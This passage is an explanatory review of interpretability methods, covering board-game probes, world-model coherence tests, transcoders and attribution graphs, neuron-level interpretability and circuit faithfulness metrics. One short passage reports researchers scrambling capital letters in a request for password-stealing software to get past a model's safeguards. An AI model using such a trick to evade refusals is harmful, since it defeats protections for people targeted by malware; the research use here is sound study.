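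The highest possible accuracy is 100%, because the moves fully determine the board. Garg therefore reports what share of the gap between the floor and 100% a probe closes:

(probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

The linear probe for black and white got 74.5% of squares right, which is below the floor. Its accuracy is no evidence that the model tracks flips, because information about who placed each disc would be enough to do better. The nonlinear probe for the same labels reached 89.2%, which closed 45% of the gap between the floor and 100%. With "mine" and "yours" as labels, the floor was 81%, and the linear probe reached 98.6%, which closed 92% of the gap. That would be very hard without information about flips.

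The floor depends on which facts the predictor receives, and Garg notes that a rough rule for guessing flips would raise it. But easy squares don't always inflate a probe's score by much. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), a study of sparse dictionaries trained on board-game models, found that leaving out blank squares and the initial board lowered a linear probe's F1 only from 0.99 to 0.98 on a chess-playing model.

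A score for whole boards would have a much lower baseline. A predictor that uses only the placement of discs can get 80% of squares right, but it still makes about 13 mistakes per board on average. It would rarely get a complete board right, because every legal move in Othello flips at least one disc. Even a modest share of perfect boards would therefore be hard to explain by placement alone.

### When the square is the wrong unit

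Changing the labels from black and white to "mine" and "yours" kept the square as the element. In Sudoku, the cell may be the wrong element. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained three sets of linear probes on their Sudoku model, which solves nearly all its test puzzles. All the probes used the activations where the clues end and the solution begins.

The first set had one probe for each of the 81 cells, which predicted the cell's digit. Accuracy peaked at about 80%. The second set had 729 probes, one for each digit in each cell, which predicted whether the digit could still go there under the basic rules. At the middle layers, these probes identified a cell's full set of candidates with an accuracy of 1.0. The third set had 243 probes, which predicted whether each digit was already present in each row, column and box. These also reached an exact-match accuracy of 1.0.

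Kniazev and Fijalkow conclude that the model organizes the puzzle by rows, columns and boxes. A digit is a candidate for a cell if it is missing from the cell's row, column and box, so information about these groups is enough to find the candidates. But it isn't enough to find the digit in a filled cell, because a 5 can appear in a cell's row, column and box without being in the cell itself.

The element being probed therefore needs to match how the model stores the information. An analyst who had tried only the first set of probes might have concluded that the model had a poor picture of the grid. At 80% accuracy with independent errors, those probes would get every digit right in a puzzle with 25 clues only about 0.4% of the time. But the probes read the activations at a single token, and the model can still look back at the tokens that contain the clues, so the low score doesn't mean that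 the model has lost a fifth of them.

Trying many elements and keeping the one with the best score could overstate what the model represents, so it is also important to test whether the model uses the information the probes find. Kniazev and Fijalkow did this in 300 positions by editing the activations to indicate that the digit the model was about to place was already in the cell's row, column and box. At most layers, the model's top choice changed in about 99% of cases.

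The perfect scores also may not mean that the probes get whole grids right. The score for candidates is per cell, and 99.9% would round to 1.0. At that accuracy, if errors were independent, about 8% of grids would contain a mistake. For digits in rows, columns and boxes, the paper describes exact match in one place as covering just one of these groups and in another as covering all 27.

Exact match can also understate how much information a model holds about the grid. When Kniazev and Fijalkow applied the same probes later in the solution, exact match fell towards zero. But at the middle layers, the probes still almost always gave higher scores to digits that were present than to digits that were absent. Exact match fell because the probes had learned the cutoff between "present" and "absent" on nearly empty grids, and it no longer suited grids that were almost full.

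### Relations between squares

A board is more than a list of squares, because the rules depend on which squares are next to each other and which discs lie in the same line. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, object that probes don't show how a model arranges its information globally. Two studies from 2026 look for this kind of structure in Othello-GPT.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, start from the fact that ordinary linear probes treat the 192 pairs of a square and a label as unrelated. Their *tensor-product probe* learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each of the three labels. It also learns to turn the activations into a matrix B, which records which label goes with which square. The score for a square s and a label c is

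rₛᵀ B f_c

The probe has to use the same three label vectors for all 64 squares, so it can work well only if the squares share some structure. It reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, while the ordinary probes have 98,304. When Lee and colleagues used a standard method to compress the ordinary probes to about the same size, their accuracy fell to 85%.

The vectors for the squares also reflected the layout of the board. About 60% of the vectors nearest to a square's own belonged to squares that touch it on the board, a much closer match than in either of two control experiments. Editing several squares at once still gave almost exactly the right legal moves. Lee and colleagues claim only that the model's linear directions can be broken down this way, not that the model itself stores the board in this form.

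The 99% is an average over squares, so it doesn't determine how many boards the probe gets entirely right. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained a tensor-product probe and ordinary probes on the same data. The tensor-product probe got 99.20% of squares right, and the ordinary ones got 99.37%. If errors on different squares were independent, this small difference would mean that the tensor-product probe got about 60% of boards entirely right and the ordinary ones about 67%.

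The main question was whether a probe could tell from activations that a move breaks the rules, which usually depends on several squares together. The positions came from computer-generated games of random legal moves, with the next move replaced by an illegal one. Some illegal moves landed on an occupied square, some trapped no discs, and some would have been legal only for the other player. A linear probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. A second probe, which also classified the type of violation, was 78% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing.

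These scores are well below the 99.4% for single squares at the same layer, but the tasks aren't equally hard. One linear probe had to classify moves on every part of the board, so 89% is only a lower limit on what the activations contain. The second probe did worst on moves to occupied squares, even though detecting them requires checking only one square. This is possibly because its input was the activations after the move, when the square is occupied whether or not it was occupied before. Cao and colleagues did not test whether the model uses the directions that their probes found.

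When Othello-GPT generated 1,000 whole games by sampling moves according to its own probabilities, 885 were legal from start to finish. Each game had 58 generated moves, so on average a move had about a 99.8% chance of being legal if all the earlier ones were.

Yuan and Søgaard found a much sharper drop in accuracy between one move and two. They retrained seven language models on Othello, and with the full set of random games, every model got the next move wrong less than 0.1% of the time. When the models produced two moves in a row, the error rate was about 3% to 6%. If each move had a separate 0.1% chance of being wrong, the two-move error rate would be about 0.2%.

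It is unclear why the two results differ so much. An error rate of 3% to 6% for every pair of moves would leave about 17% to 41% of 58-move games fully legal, far fewer than Cao and colleagues found. The models differed, as did the way they produced moves, so the two-move result may not carry over to the original Othello-GPT.

### Valid steps on an incoherent map

A model can choose a valid next step almost every time and still have a poor picture of the whole. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four played on a grid of seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a valid next move in more than 99% of positions, because any column that isn't full is a legal move.

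A model whose next steps are exactly right in every situation has provably recovered the rules completely. This is not guaranteed for a model that is almost always right. Two different boards can allow the same next move and many of the same moves after that, so a model that confuses them may make no visible mistake for a long time.

Their main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan. They trained transformers on lists of turns from a starting point to a destination, following either shortest routes, slightly altered shortest routes or random walks. In all three cases, nearly 100% of the predicted next turns were valid, and a linear probe identified the current intersection with 91% to 99% accuracy.

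They then gave each model two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, so the same continuations should be valid after both. The models' average scores were 0.10 for shortest routes, 0.05 for altered routes and 0.50 for random walks, where 1 is perfect. Each pair of routes scores either 1 or 0, and it scores 0 if the model accepts even one continuation after the first route but rejects it after the second. Low scores might therefore come from many small, unrelated errors.

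A further experiment makes that explanation unlikely. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes and found streets that ran in impossible directions or would have needed flyovers across other streets. They also reconstructed a map from correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate, and this map was much closer to the real one. The model's errors are therefore less compatible with a coherent map than equally frequent random errors would be.

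Detours also affected the models differently. The model trained on shortest routes gave valid directions for 99% of trips without detours, 69% when each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by another valid turn, and 8% when that chance was 10%. The random-walk model still gave valid directions for 74% of trips when three quarters of its turns were replaced.

Vafa and colleagues also tested the two Othello models from Li and colleagues. The model trained on random games did well, and played almost perfectly even after they replaced some of its moves. The model trained on human games treated most pairs of openings that led to the same board as if they led to different boards, and it failed as soon as they replaced any moves. Its probes had got 90.6% of squares right, but if errors were independent, only about one board in 500 would be entirely correct at that accuracy.

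In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues studied how models learn new tasks from small amounts of data. In one task, they gave every board a random label of 0 or 1 and trained a model on a few examples. A model that relies on the board should give the same answer for all move sequences that lead to the same board, and often different answers for different boards. The Othello models instead tended to group boards by their legal next moves.

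The same team trained a model that accurately predicted the orbits of planets. When they retrained it to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a law of gravity that made no physical sense and changed from sample to sample. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that this happened even with 20 billion tokens of training data, and that the cause remained unclear.

Vafa and colleagues argue that ordinary probes can't show which picture a model uses, because a probe may be able to read several from the same activations. Their Othello result doesn't necessarily contradict the editing experiments, though. A model could compute the board in its middle layers and then keep mainly what it needs to choose the next move. New tasks might draw more on what it kept than on the board it computed earlier.

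### Can a partly wrong board still be real?

Defenders of the original Othello work can reply that a representation can be real without being complete. The best evidence for this comes from the end of the game, where fewer boards are fully readable and the model often finds the legal moves before probes can read the board. When Nanda and colleagues edited squares in 1,000 positions after move 30, the model made an average of 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without the edit. By the earlier calculation, its top moves were exactly the legal ones in at least 94% of cases. The model was therefore still using the board information when that information was less accurate.

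The taxi results partly support the same reply, because an inconsistent map was still useful for finding a way through the city. The random-walk model failed the route-matching test about half the time, but it handled detours far better than the other two models.

This reply is evidence against the claim that Othello-GPT has only memorized surface patterns. It doesn't show that the model represents the whole board correctly in any given position, because the researchers chose which squares to edit, and a model can respond correctly to an edit while representing another square incorrectly. For the model trained on random games, the tests by Vafa and colleagues are stronger evidence of a coherent board than any accuracy on single squares, because they check whether different move sequences that reach the same position lead to the same predictions.

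## Do well-explained features add up to a well-explained model?

Clear explanations of single features don't guarantee a good explanation of the model. In the best-known test, researchers rebuilt part of a language model from its features, and the rebuilt model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time.

The probes in the previous section tested for properties researchers had chosen in advance, such as the colour of a square. Nobody has a complete list of the properties a language model tracks, so researchers also train *dictionaries*, which learn a set of features from the activations.

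### How a dictionary splits activations

A transformer has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and *MLP* layers process the information at each token with many *neurons*, simple units that each output one number. Each layer reads from a running list of numbers called the residual stream and adds its result to it. A single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a model has more concepts than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

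A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that tries to separate the concepts again. It approximates a list of activations x as a weighted sum:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + b

Each d is a fixed direction for one feature, each f is that feature's strength on the current input, and b is a constant. Training reduces the sum of the approximation error and a penalty on the features' total strength, so only a few features are active at once.

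A sparse autoencoder describes the model's state at one point, but not how the model gets from one state to the next. A *transcoder* reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, using sparse features in between, so it can take the layer's place. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used *cross-layer transcoders*, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. They were trained on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

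### Scores for layers and features

Reconstruction error measures how far the predicted activations are from the real ones. Researchers usually normalize it so that 0% is perfect and 100% matches always guessing the average. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and its error was about 11.5%. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active, and its error was 21.7%.

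A low error can simply mean that a layer is easy to imitate. In *DifFRACT* (2026), transcoders for an image generator fit the layers that handle the text prompt better than those that handle the image. The paper attributes this to the text layers mostly passing their input along with little change.

Explanation scores measure how well people or language models can interpret a feature. A person or a language model reads the texts that activate the feature most and writes a short description. A judge then uses the description to predict where else the feature will fire. Ameisen and colleagues used two measures of interpretability based on a language model's judgments, and both improved as the dictionaries of features grew.

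A convincing description can still be too broad. Ameisen and colleagues found many features that seemed to make Haiku output a particular word, but when they wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no feature was active on all twelve. They also mislabelled several features involved in addition, and noticed only because they could check those features against every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. For example, they had thought from text examples that one feature fired for any sum ending in 5, but it actually fired when a number ending in 6 was added to one ending in 9.

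Features can look meaningful even when a model has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon that seemed to show it responding to photographs of people. An explanation score therefore needs to be compared with one from an untrained network, a comparison Li and colleagues made for their Othello probes.

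### From single pieces to a chess position

Board games have known answers against which researchers can check features. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* reports two scores for each of more than 500 sparse autoencoders trained on Othello-GPT and more than 500 trained on a chess model.

The first score, *coverage*, takes each property of the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", and finds the single feature that detects it best. It then averages the F1 scores of these features. Chess has 768 such properties, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares.

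The second score, *board reconstruction*, tests whether the features together reveal the position. Using 1,000 games, the researchers found which features correctly indicate a given property at least 95% of the times they fire. In another 1,000 games, they predicted that a property was present whenever any of its reliable features fired. The score is the F1 for each board, averaged over all boards.

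A dictionary can score well on coverage and badly on board reconstruction, or the reverse. Suppose ten features each detect a different tenth of the knights on f3, with no false alarms. Each feature's F1 is only 0.18, so coverage is poor, but board reconstruction works well because together they find every knight. Now suppose a single feature fires for every knight on f3, but one in ten of its signals is a false alarm. Its F1 is 0.95, so coverage is good, but board reconstruction doesn't use the feature because it is right only 90% of the time.

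Board reconstruction still gives partial credit for boards that are not exactly right. A prediction that finds 31 of 32 pieces and adds no false ones has an F1 of 0.984, so a dictionary could average 0.984 without getting any board exactly right. Both scores also measure only the properties that researchers thought to list.

### Replacing every layer at once

Language models have no such answer key, so researchers compare the rebuilt model with the original. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the output of every MLP layer in the 18-layer model with the transcoder's reconstruction, and let the attention layers run as usual. With the largest transcoder, the most likely next token was the same as the original model's on 50% of prompts. Smaller transcoders and sets of separate transcoders for each layer did worse.

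The prompts were short passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, with books left out. Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to leave out "boring" ones. The two models would probably agree more often on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens. But agreeing on a whole answer is much harder than agreeing on one token. If the models had a 90% chance of agreeing on each token, independently of the others, they would produce the same 20 tokens in a row only about 12% of the time.

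The 50% figure is from March 2025, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, still cites it. Some newer results are much higher. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched the original on 98.7% of tokens. The two results aren't comparable, though, because that study used 50 prompts for each stage of its memory tasks rather than difficult tokens from varied text.

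Ameisen and colleagues call substitution a "hard" evaluation, because one error anywhere can badly affect the output. The 18-layer model has 17 MLP layers. If each replacement had an independent 96% chance of leaving the answer unchanged, the answer would stay the same through all 17 replacements 50% of the time.

Real errors are not independent in this way, because each layer's input depends on the layers before it. The transcoder was trained on the original model's activations, but once it replaces the MLP layers, its features at later layers receive input that earlier reconstructions have altered. This input may be unlike anything in the training data, so the features can add new errors to those carried over from earlier layers. Measuring each layer's error on the original activations doesn't show how large this effect will be.

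*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore uses separate terms for the two tests. *Reconstruction* is how well a transcoder imitates one layer, and *replacement* is how well the rebuilt model imitates the original as a whole. The paper measures replacement by how often the two models agree on the top token and how much their next-token probabilities differ. It argues that replacement matters because the rebuilt model should be able to explain behaviour on its own and should respond to changes as the original does.

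### What the correction terms repair

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues use a *local replacement model* that corrects the reconstruction errors. They first run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns. At each layer and token, they also record the difference between the real MLP output y and the reconstruction ŷ. They then add this difference back:

ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y

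The local model's activations and output now match the original's exactly on that prompt. This match is no evidence that the features are good, because any dictionary would produce it. Even an empty one would, since the correction would then supply the entire MLP output.

A better measure is how much the corrections contribute to the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues draw an *attribution graph*, which maps how prompt tokens influence features and how features influence each other and the output. The corrections appear as *error nodes*, which affect other parts of the graph but are themselves unexplained.

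Each graph gets two scores. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes, so it gives partial credit. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without reaching an error node. In one example, a cross-layer transcoder and a set of per-layer transcoders had almost the same completeness scores, 0.80 and 0.78, but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37.

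Path length probably explains much of this difference. On another prompt, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. If errors entered independently at each step, these lengths and the completeness scores would give replacement scores of 0.60 (0.80^2.3) and 0.40 (0.78^3.7). Both are close to the real scores, although the agreement may be partly luck because the lengths come from a different prompt.

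The corrections also leave the attention patterns unexplained. In one example, Haiku had to choose the year World War II ended from three options, and correctly answered B. The graph traced the answer to a feature that fired near option B, but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. That step depended on the attention patterns, which the method takes as given.

### The right output by a different route

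A replacement model can also produce the right output through a different mechanism from the original model's. Suppose feature A activates feature B in the original model, and B then activates feature C. If A and B almost always occur together in the training data, a cross-layer transcoder can learn to produce C directly from A. Its output will be correct, but its graph will leave out B's role. Removing B would change C in the original model but not in the replacement.

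The training penalty encourages shortcuts like this. Ameisen and colleagues penalize each feature according to the combined length of its outputs to all layers. If a feature writes to one layer, adding an equally large output to another raises the combined length by only about 41%, while activating a second feature of the same size would double the penalty.

They acknowledge a possible case in their own results, from the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which calls for the answer "Denmark". In the per-layer transcoders, features for Copenhagen activated one for Denmark, and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain, which made the graph easier to read. But if the original model uses the longer chain, the shorter graph misrepresents the mechanism. The short paths that help the cross-layer transcoder's replacement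 score may therefore sometimes make its graphs less faithful to the original model.

Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs by switching off features on 20 prompts and measuring the effect on later features in the original model. The graphs predicted the relative size of these effects fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect.

A broader test gave weaker results. It applied the same change to the original model and the local replacement model, then compared the effects at later layers. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so they pointed in similar directions, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The effects diverged even more in size than in direction, and the problem was worse for larger dictionaries. The larger dictionaries also had lower reconstruction error and better explanation scores, so better scores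 on the parts did not make the replacement model as a whole more faithful to the original.

### Are single neurons already clear?

Researchers turned to dictionaries largely because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret, but several studies from late 2026 dispute that they are. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) estimates that about 90% of *neuron poles* in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron whose activation can be positive or negative has two. Another 7% or so of poles have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

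The new estimate comes from preliminary audits. Cammarata writes that it is only a rough guide and depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job. The subtitle of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* supports the general view, describing many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise".

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) measured what a neuron adds to the model's output on a particular occasion, not just what makes it fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" both when the text is about the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. The neuron makes the same contribution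 in both cases, although the texts that activate it make it seem to have two unrelated functions.

Neither result shows that researchers can explain a computation that uses many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to alter many neurons before a model would answer a factual question incorrectly. Most of those neurons represented something related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are spread across many neurons but still readable. However, the model's answer depends on the sum of the neurons' contributions. A description that gives each neuron's subject but not the exact size of its contribution may not be enough to predict that sum.

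The number of neurons involved can be very large. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, studied a model whose MLP layers consist of many *experts*, only some of which run on each token. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in those experts, the model's loss, or prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. But inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models, allowing the same increase in loss, and found that larger models need more neurons per token, though a smaller share of the total. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

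Qwen3-14B, a smaller relative of the model that Cammarata audited, needed about 187,000 neurons per token. If 2% to 4% of those were not understood, that would be roughly 3,700 to 7,500 neurons per token. The percentage alone doesn't show whether these neurons have little effect or matter most on unusual inputs.

Tigges and colleagues also tested written descriptions of neurons. A judge model that read a description could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations, the simulation undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. This is a stricter test, because the simulated values have to work inside the model, but it simulates only one neuron. To test whether the descriptions explain the whole model, researchers would have to simulate all the neurons at once, and the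 errors could then compound as they do with transcoders.

The experiment that removed weak activations doesn't fill this gap, because it kept the real values of the strong ones. It shows that the model can run on relatively few neurons, but not that anyone can predict what those neurons will do.

### Is a partial explanation enough?

Many researchers reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the whole model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion to *Circuit Tracing*, examines how Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The attribution graph suggested that Haiku first worked out "Texas" and then "Austin". To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, and its answer changed to Sacramento. The graph left out much of the computation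 but correctly predicted the effect of this change.

Lindsey and colleagues present such cases as proof that particular mechanisms exist, not as a general account of Haiku. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even in the successful cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Neurons can also be useful without a full account of the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen for their meaning generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given extra training.

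Two leading interpretability teams have moved towards such uses. Google DeepMind's team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but it now prioritises work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

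Partial explanations are much weaker evidence that a mechanism is absent. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Haiku writes rhyming poems and found features for planned rhyme words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the dictionary may have lacked features for the planned words.

The gaps can also fall where an explanation matters most. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software, scrambling the capital letters in the request to get past its safeguards, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal.

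## Does a circuit that is faithful on average explain each input?

A circuit that is faithful on average often doesn't explain every input. It can closely reproduce a model's behaviour across a dataset and still give the wrong answer on some inputs. A bad score on a single input can also mislead, because some common scores become unstable when the model barely responds to that input.

The cross-layer transcoders in the previous section replace parts of a model with learned imitations. A circuit instead keeps only a small share of the model's own components and of the connections between them.

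### Testing a circuit by replacement

Much of this work uses GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 MLP layers and 144 *attention heads*, the units that make up its attention layers. *MechRL* (2026) treats these components as points in a graph, joined by edges that carry one component's output to another's input. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) counts 32,491 edges in this graph.

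The best-studied task is *indirect object identification*. Given a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the shop. Mary gave a drink to", the model should continue with "John". To test a proposed circuit, researchers run the model on a replacement sentence with different names and store its activations. They then run it on the original sentence, but set every edge outside the circuit to its stored value from the replacement sentence. If the circuit contains everything the task needs, the answer should still be "John".

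Researchers can replace edges one at a time because each component adds its output to the residual stream. To replace an edge, they subtract the earlier component's normal output from the later component's input and add the output it produces when the model runs on the replacement sentence. Other later components can still receive the earlier component's normal output.

Finally, they compare the circuit's output with the full model's. One common measure is the *KL divergence*, where M(t) and C(t) are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to each possible next token t:

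D = Σ M(t) ln(M(t)/C(t))

D is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the model is certain of one token and the circuit gives that token a probability of 90%, D is about 0.1. If the circuit gives it 1%, D is about 4.6, and lower probabilities make D larger.

Some researchers replace the values on edges outside the circuit with zeros or with averages over many sentences. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), this choice changes what the circuit has to do. Averages over similar sentences preserve the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. Zeros remove that information, so the circuit also has to determine that a name should come next.

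### Edges, averages and single inputs

Researchers can score a circuit by its edges, by its average faithfulness over a dataset, or by its faithfulness on each input.

An edge score compares the circuit with a reference circuit, usually one that people worked out by hand. The share of edges classified correctly is nearly useless, because most edges belong to neither circuit. One version of the published circuit for indirect object identification has 963 edges, so a method that returned an empty circuit would classify about 97% of GPT-2 small's edges correctly. Researchers therefore often use *Jaccard similarity*, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

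Measuring average faithfulness doesn't require a reference circuit. For example, in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran published circuits on 100 new prompts, with three replacement prompts for each. The circuit for indirect object identification gave the same answer as the model in 99% of these runs. The circuit for completing *docstrings*, the descriptions that programmers write inside Python functions, did so in only 34%.

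The 99% figure means that three of the 300 runs disagreed. The average would be the same whether all three came from one difficult prompt or from three different ones.

Average accuracy is even less informative. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines whether circuits explain a model's errors, and counts an error on an input when the model ranks another candidate above the right answer. Suppose a model and its circuit each choose between two candidates and are each right 90% of the time. They may agree on every input, or on as few as 80% if they never err on the same input, in which case the circuit explains none of the model's errors despite having the same accuracy.

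### How bad are the worst inputs?

The best-known test of single inputs is *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024). It examined the published circuits for indirect object identification, docstrings, and a "greater-than" task, in which GPT-2 small should complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17" with a number above 41.

For each task, the *mixed* test paired each of 1,000 inputs with each of 1,000 replacement inputs, giving a million pairs. A sentence about a necklace in a restaurant could therefore get its replacement values from one about a drink in a garden. The *matched* test also used a million pairs, but each replacement kept the same object and place and changed only the names. The table gives the KL divergence between the model and the circuit.

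| Circuit | Pairs | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Mixed | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Indirect object | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Mixed | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Mixed | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

In the mixed test, the indirect-object circuit was far from the model even on average. The matched test better shows how an average can hide failures, because its mean is fairly low but its maximum is 15 times as high.

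The circuit also seems to fail differently in the two tests. In eight of the ten worst mixed cases, its top prediction was "them", which doesn't identify a single person. In all ten of the worst matched cases that the paper lists, it predicted the giver's name instead of the recipient's, which is the mistake the circuit is supposed to prevent.

The argument for mixed pairs is that the published explanation of the circuit involves only names. If that explanation is complete, changing the object or the place should make no difference. The circuit gets some ordinary sentences badly wrong even in the matched test, which a critic could call fairer because researchers originally found the circuit with matched replacements.

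The exact values from the mixed test need some caution. In two of the ten worst cases, the circuit and the model had the same name as their top choice, yet the listed divergence was above 13. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the circuit's top choice must have a probability of at least about 1 in 50,000. If the model was nearly certain of that name, the divergence could hardly be more than 11.

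The failures may follow a pattern. The indirect-object circuit did especially badly when the object was a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The ten worst pairs are weak evidence of a pattern because they contain only six different sentences, three of them about a basketball. The full sample, broken down by object, gives stronger evidence, but the dataset has only eight objects.

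The greater-than circuit did best. Even in its ten worst mixed cases, its top choice matched the model's. It diverged most from the model on sentences such as one with the year 1694, which has only five valid endings, when the replacements came from years ending in 01, for which almost any ending is valid.

### How many inputs are enough?

No sample can establish the worst case, but a sample can put a limit on a high percentile. Suppose researchers draw n independent inputs and want an upper limit on the true p-th percentile of the divergence, with p written as a fraction. They choose a small margin ε, sort the n divergences from low to high, and take the one at position k, which is (p + ε)n rounded up. This value is too low only if at least k of the inputs fall below the true percentile. Each input does so with probability p, so the binomial distribution gives the chance that the limit holds:

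P(limit holds) = P(at most k − 1 of n inputs fall below the true percentile)

Setting a limit on the 99th percentile of divergence with 95% confidence and a margin of 0.5 percentage points requires 1,049 inputs. The limit is the sixth-highest divergence in that sample. Setting a limit on the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and a margin of 0.05 percentage points requires 31,236 inputs.

Each sentence appears in 1,000 of the million mixed pairs, so the pairs aren't independent. The paper conservatively treats them as 1,000 samples, which still gives about 93% confidence in a limit on the 99th percentile. The result applies only to inputs drawn the same way, and it leaves out the worst 1%. If romantic sentences are rare in the sample, a circuit could fail on all of them and still pass.

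### When a bad score comes from the scoring

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that extremely poor faithfulness scores on single inputs are mostly harmless. Their main example is subject-verb agreement. When "the books on the table" becomes "the book on the table", the model should shift from plural verbs to singular ones. Faithfulness is the size of this shift in the circuit divided by its size in the full model, and *unfaithfulness* is how far that ratio is from 1.

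Adding edges to a circuit can make it less faithful on a given input. For one sentence, unfaithfulness was 0.267 with 31 edges, then rose to about 80 as Wu and colleagues added more. A made-up case shows how this can happen. Suppose the model's total shift is 0.1, and three paths contribute 0.1, 3 and −3. A circuit with only the first path reproduces the total shift exactly, so its unfaithfulness is 0. Adding the second path raises the shift to 3.1 and unfaithfulness to 30. Adding the third brings unfaithfulness back to 0, because the second and third paths cancel.

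The jump is so large because faithfulness divides by the model's own shift, which is close to zero here. Wu and colleagues found that the most extreme scores usually came from inputs like this. When they measured the gap between circuit and model without dividing by the shift, it tended to be larger on inputs where the model's shift was large. They conclude that comparing the unfaithfulness of two inputs doesn't show which circuit better recovers the model's behaviour.

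This is a good reason to distrust ratios for single inputs, but it doesn't explain the indirect-object circuit's failures. KL divergence doesn't divide by the size of the model's response, and a circuit that outputs the giver's name is wrong under any score. Checking whether the circuit and the model give the same top answer avoids the problem with ratios, but it misses shifts in probability that don't change that answer.

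### Different edges, same mechanism

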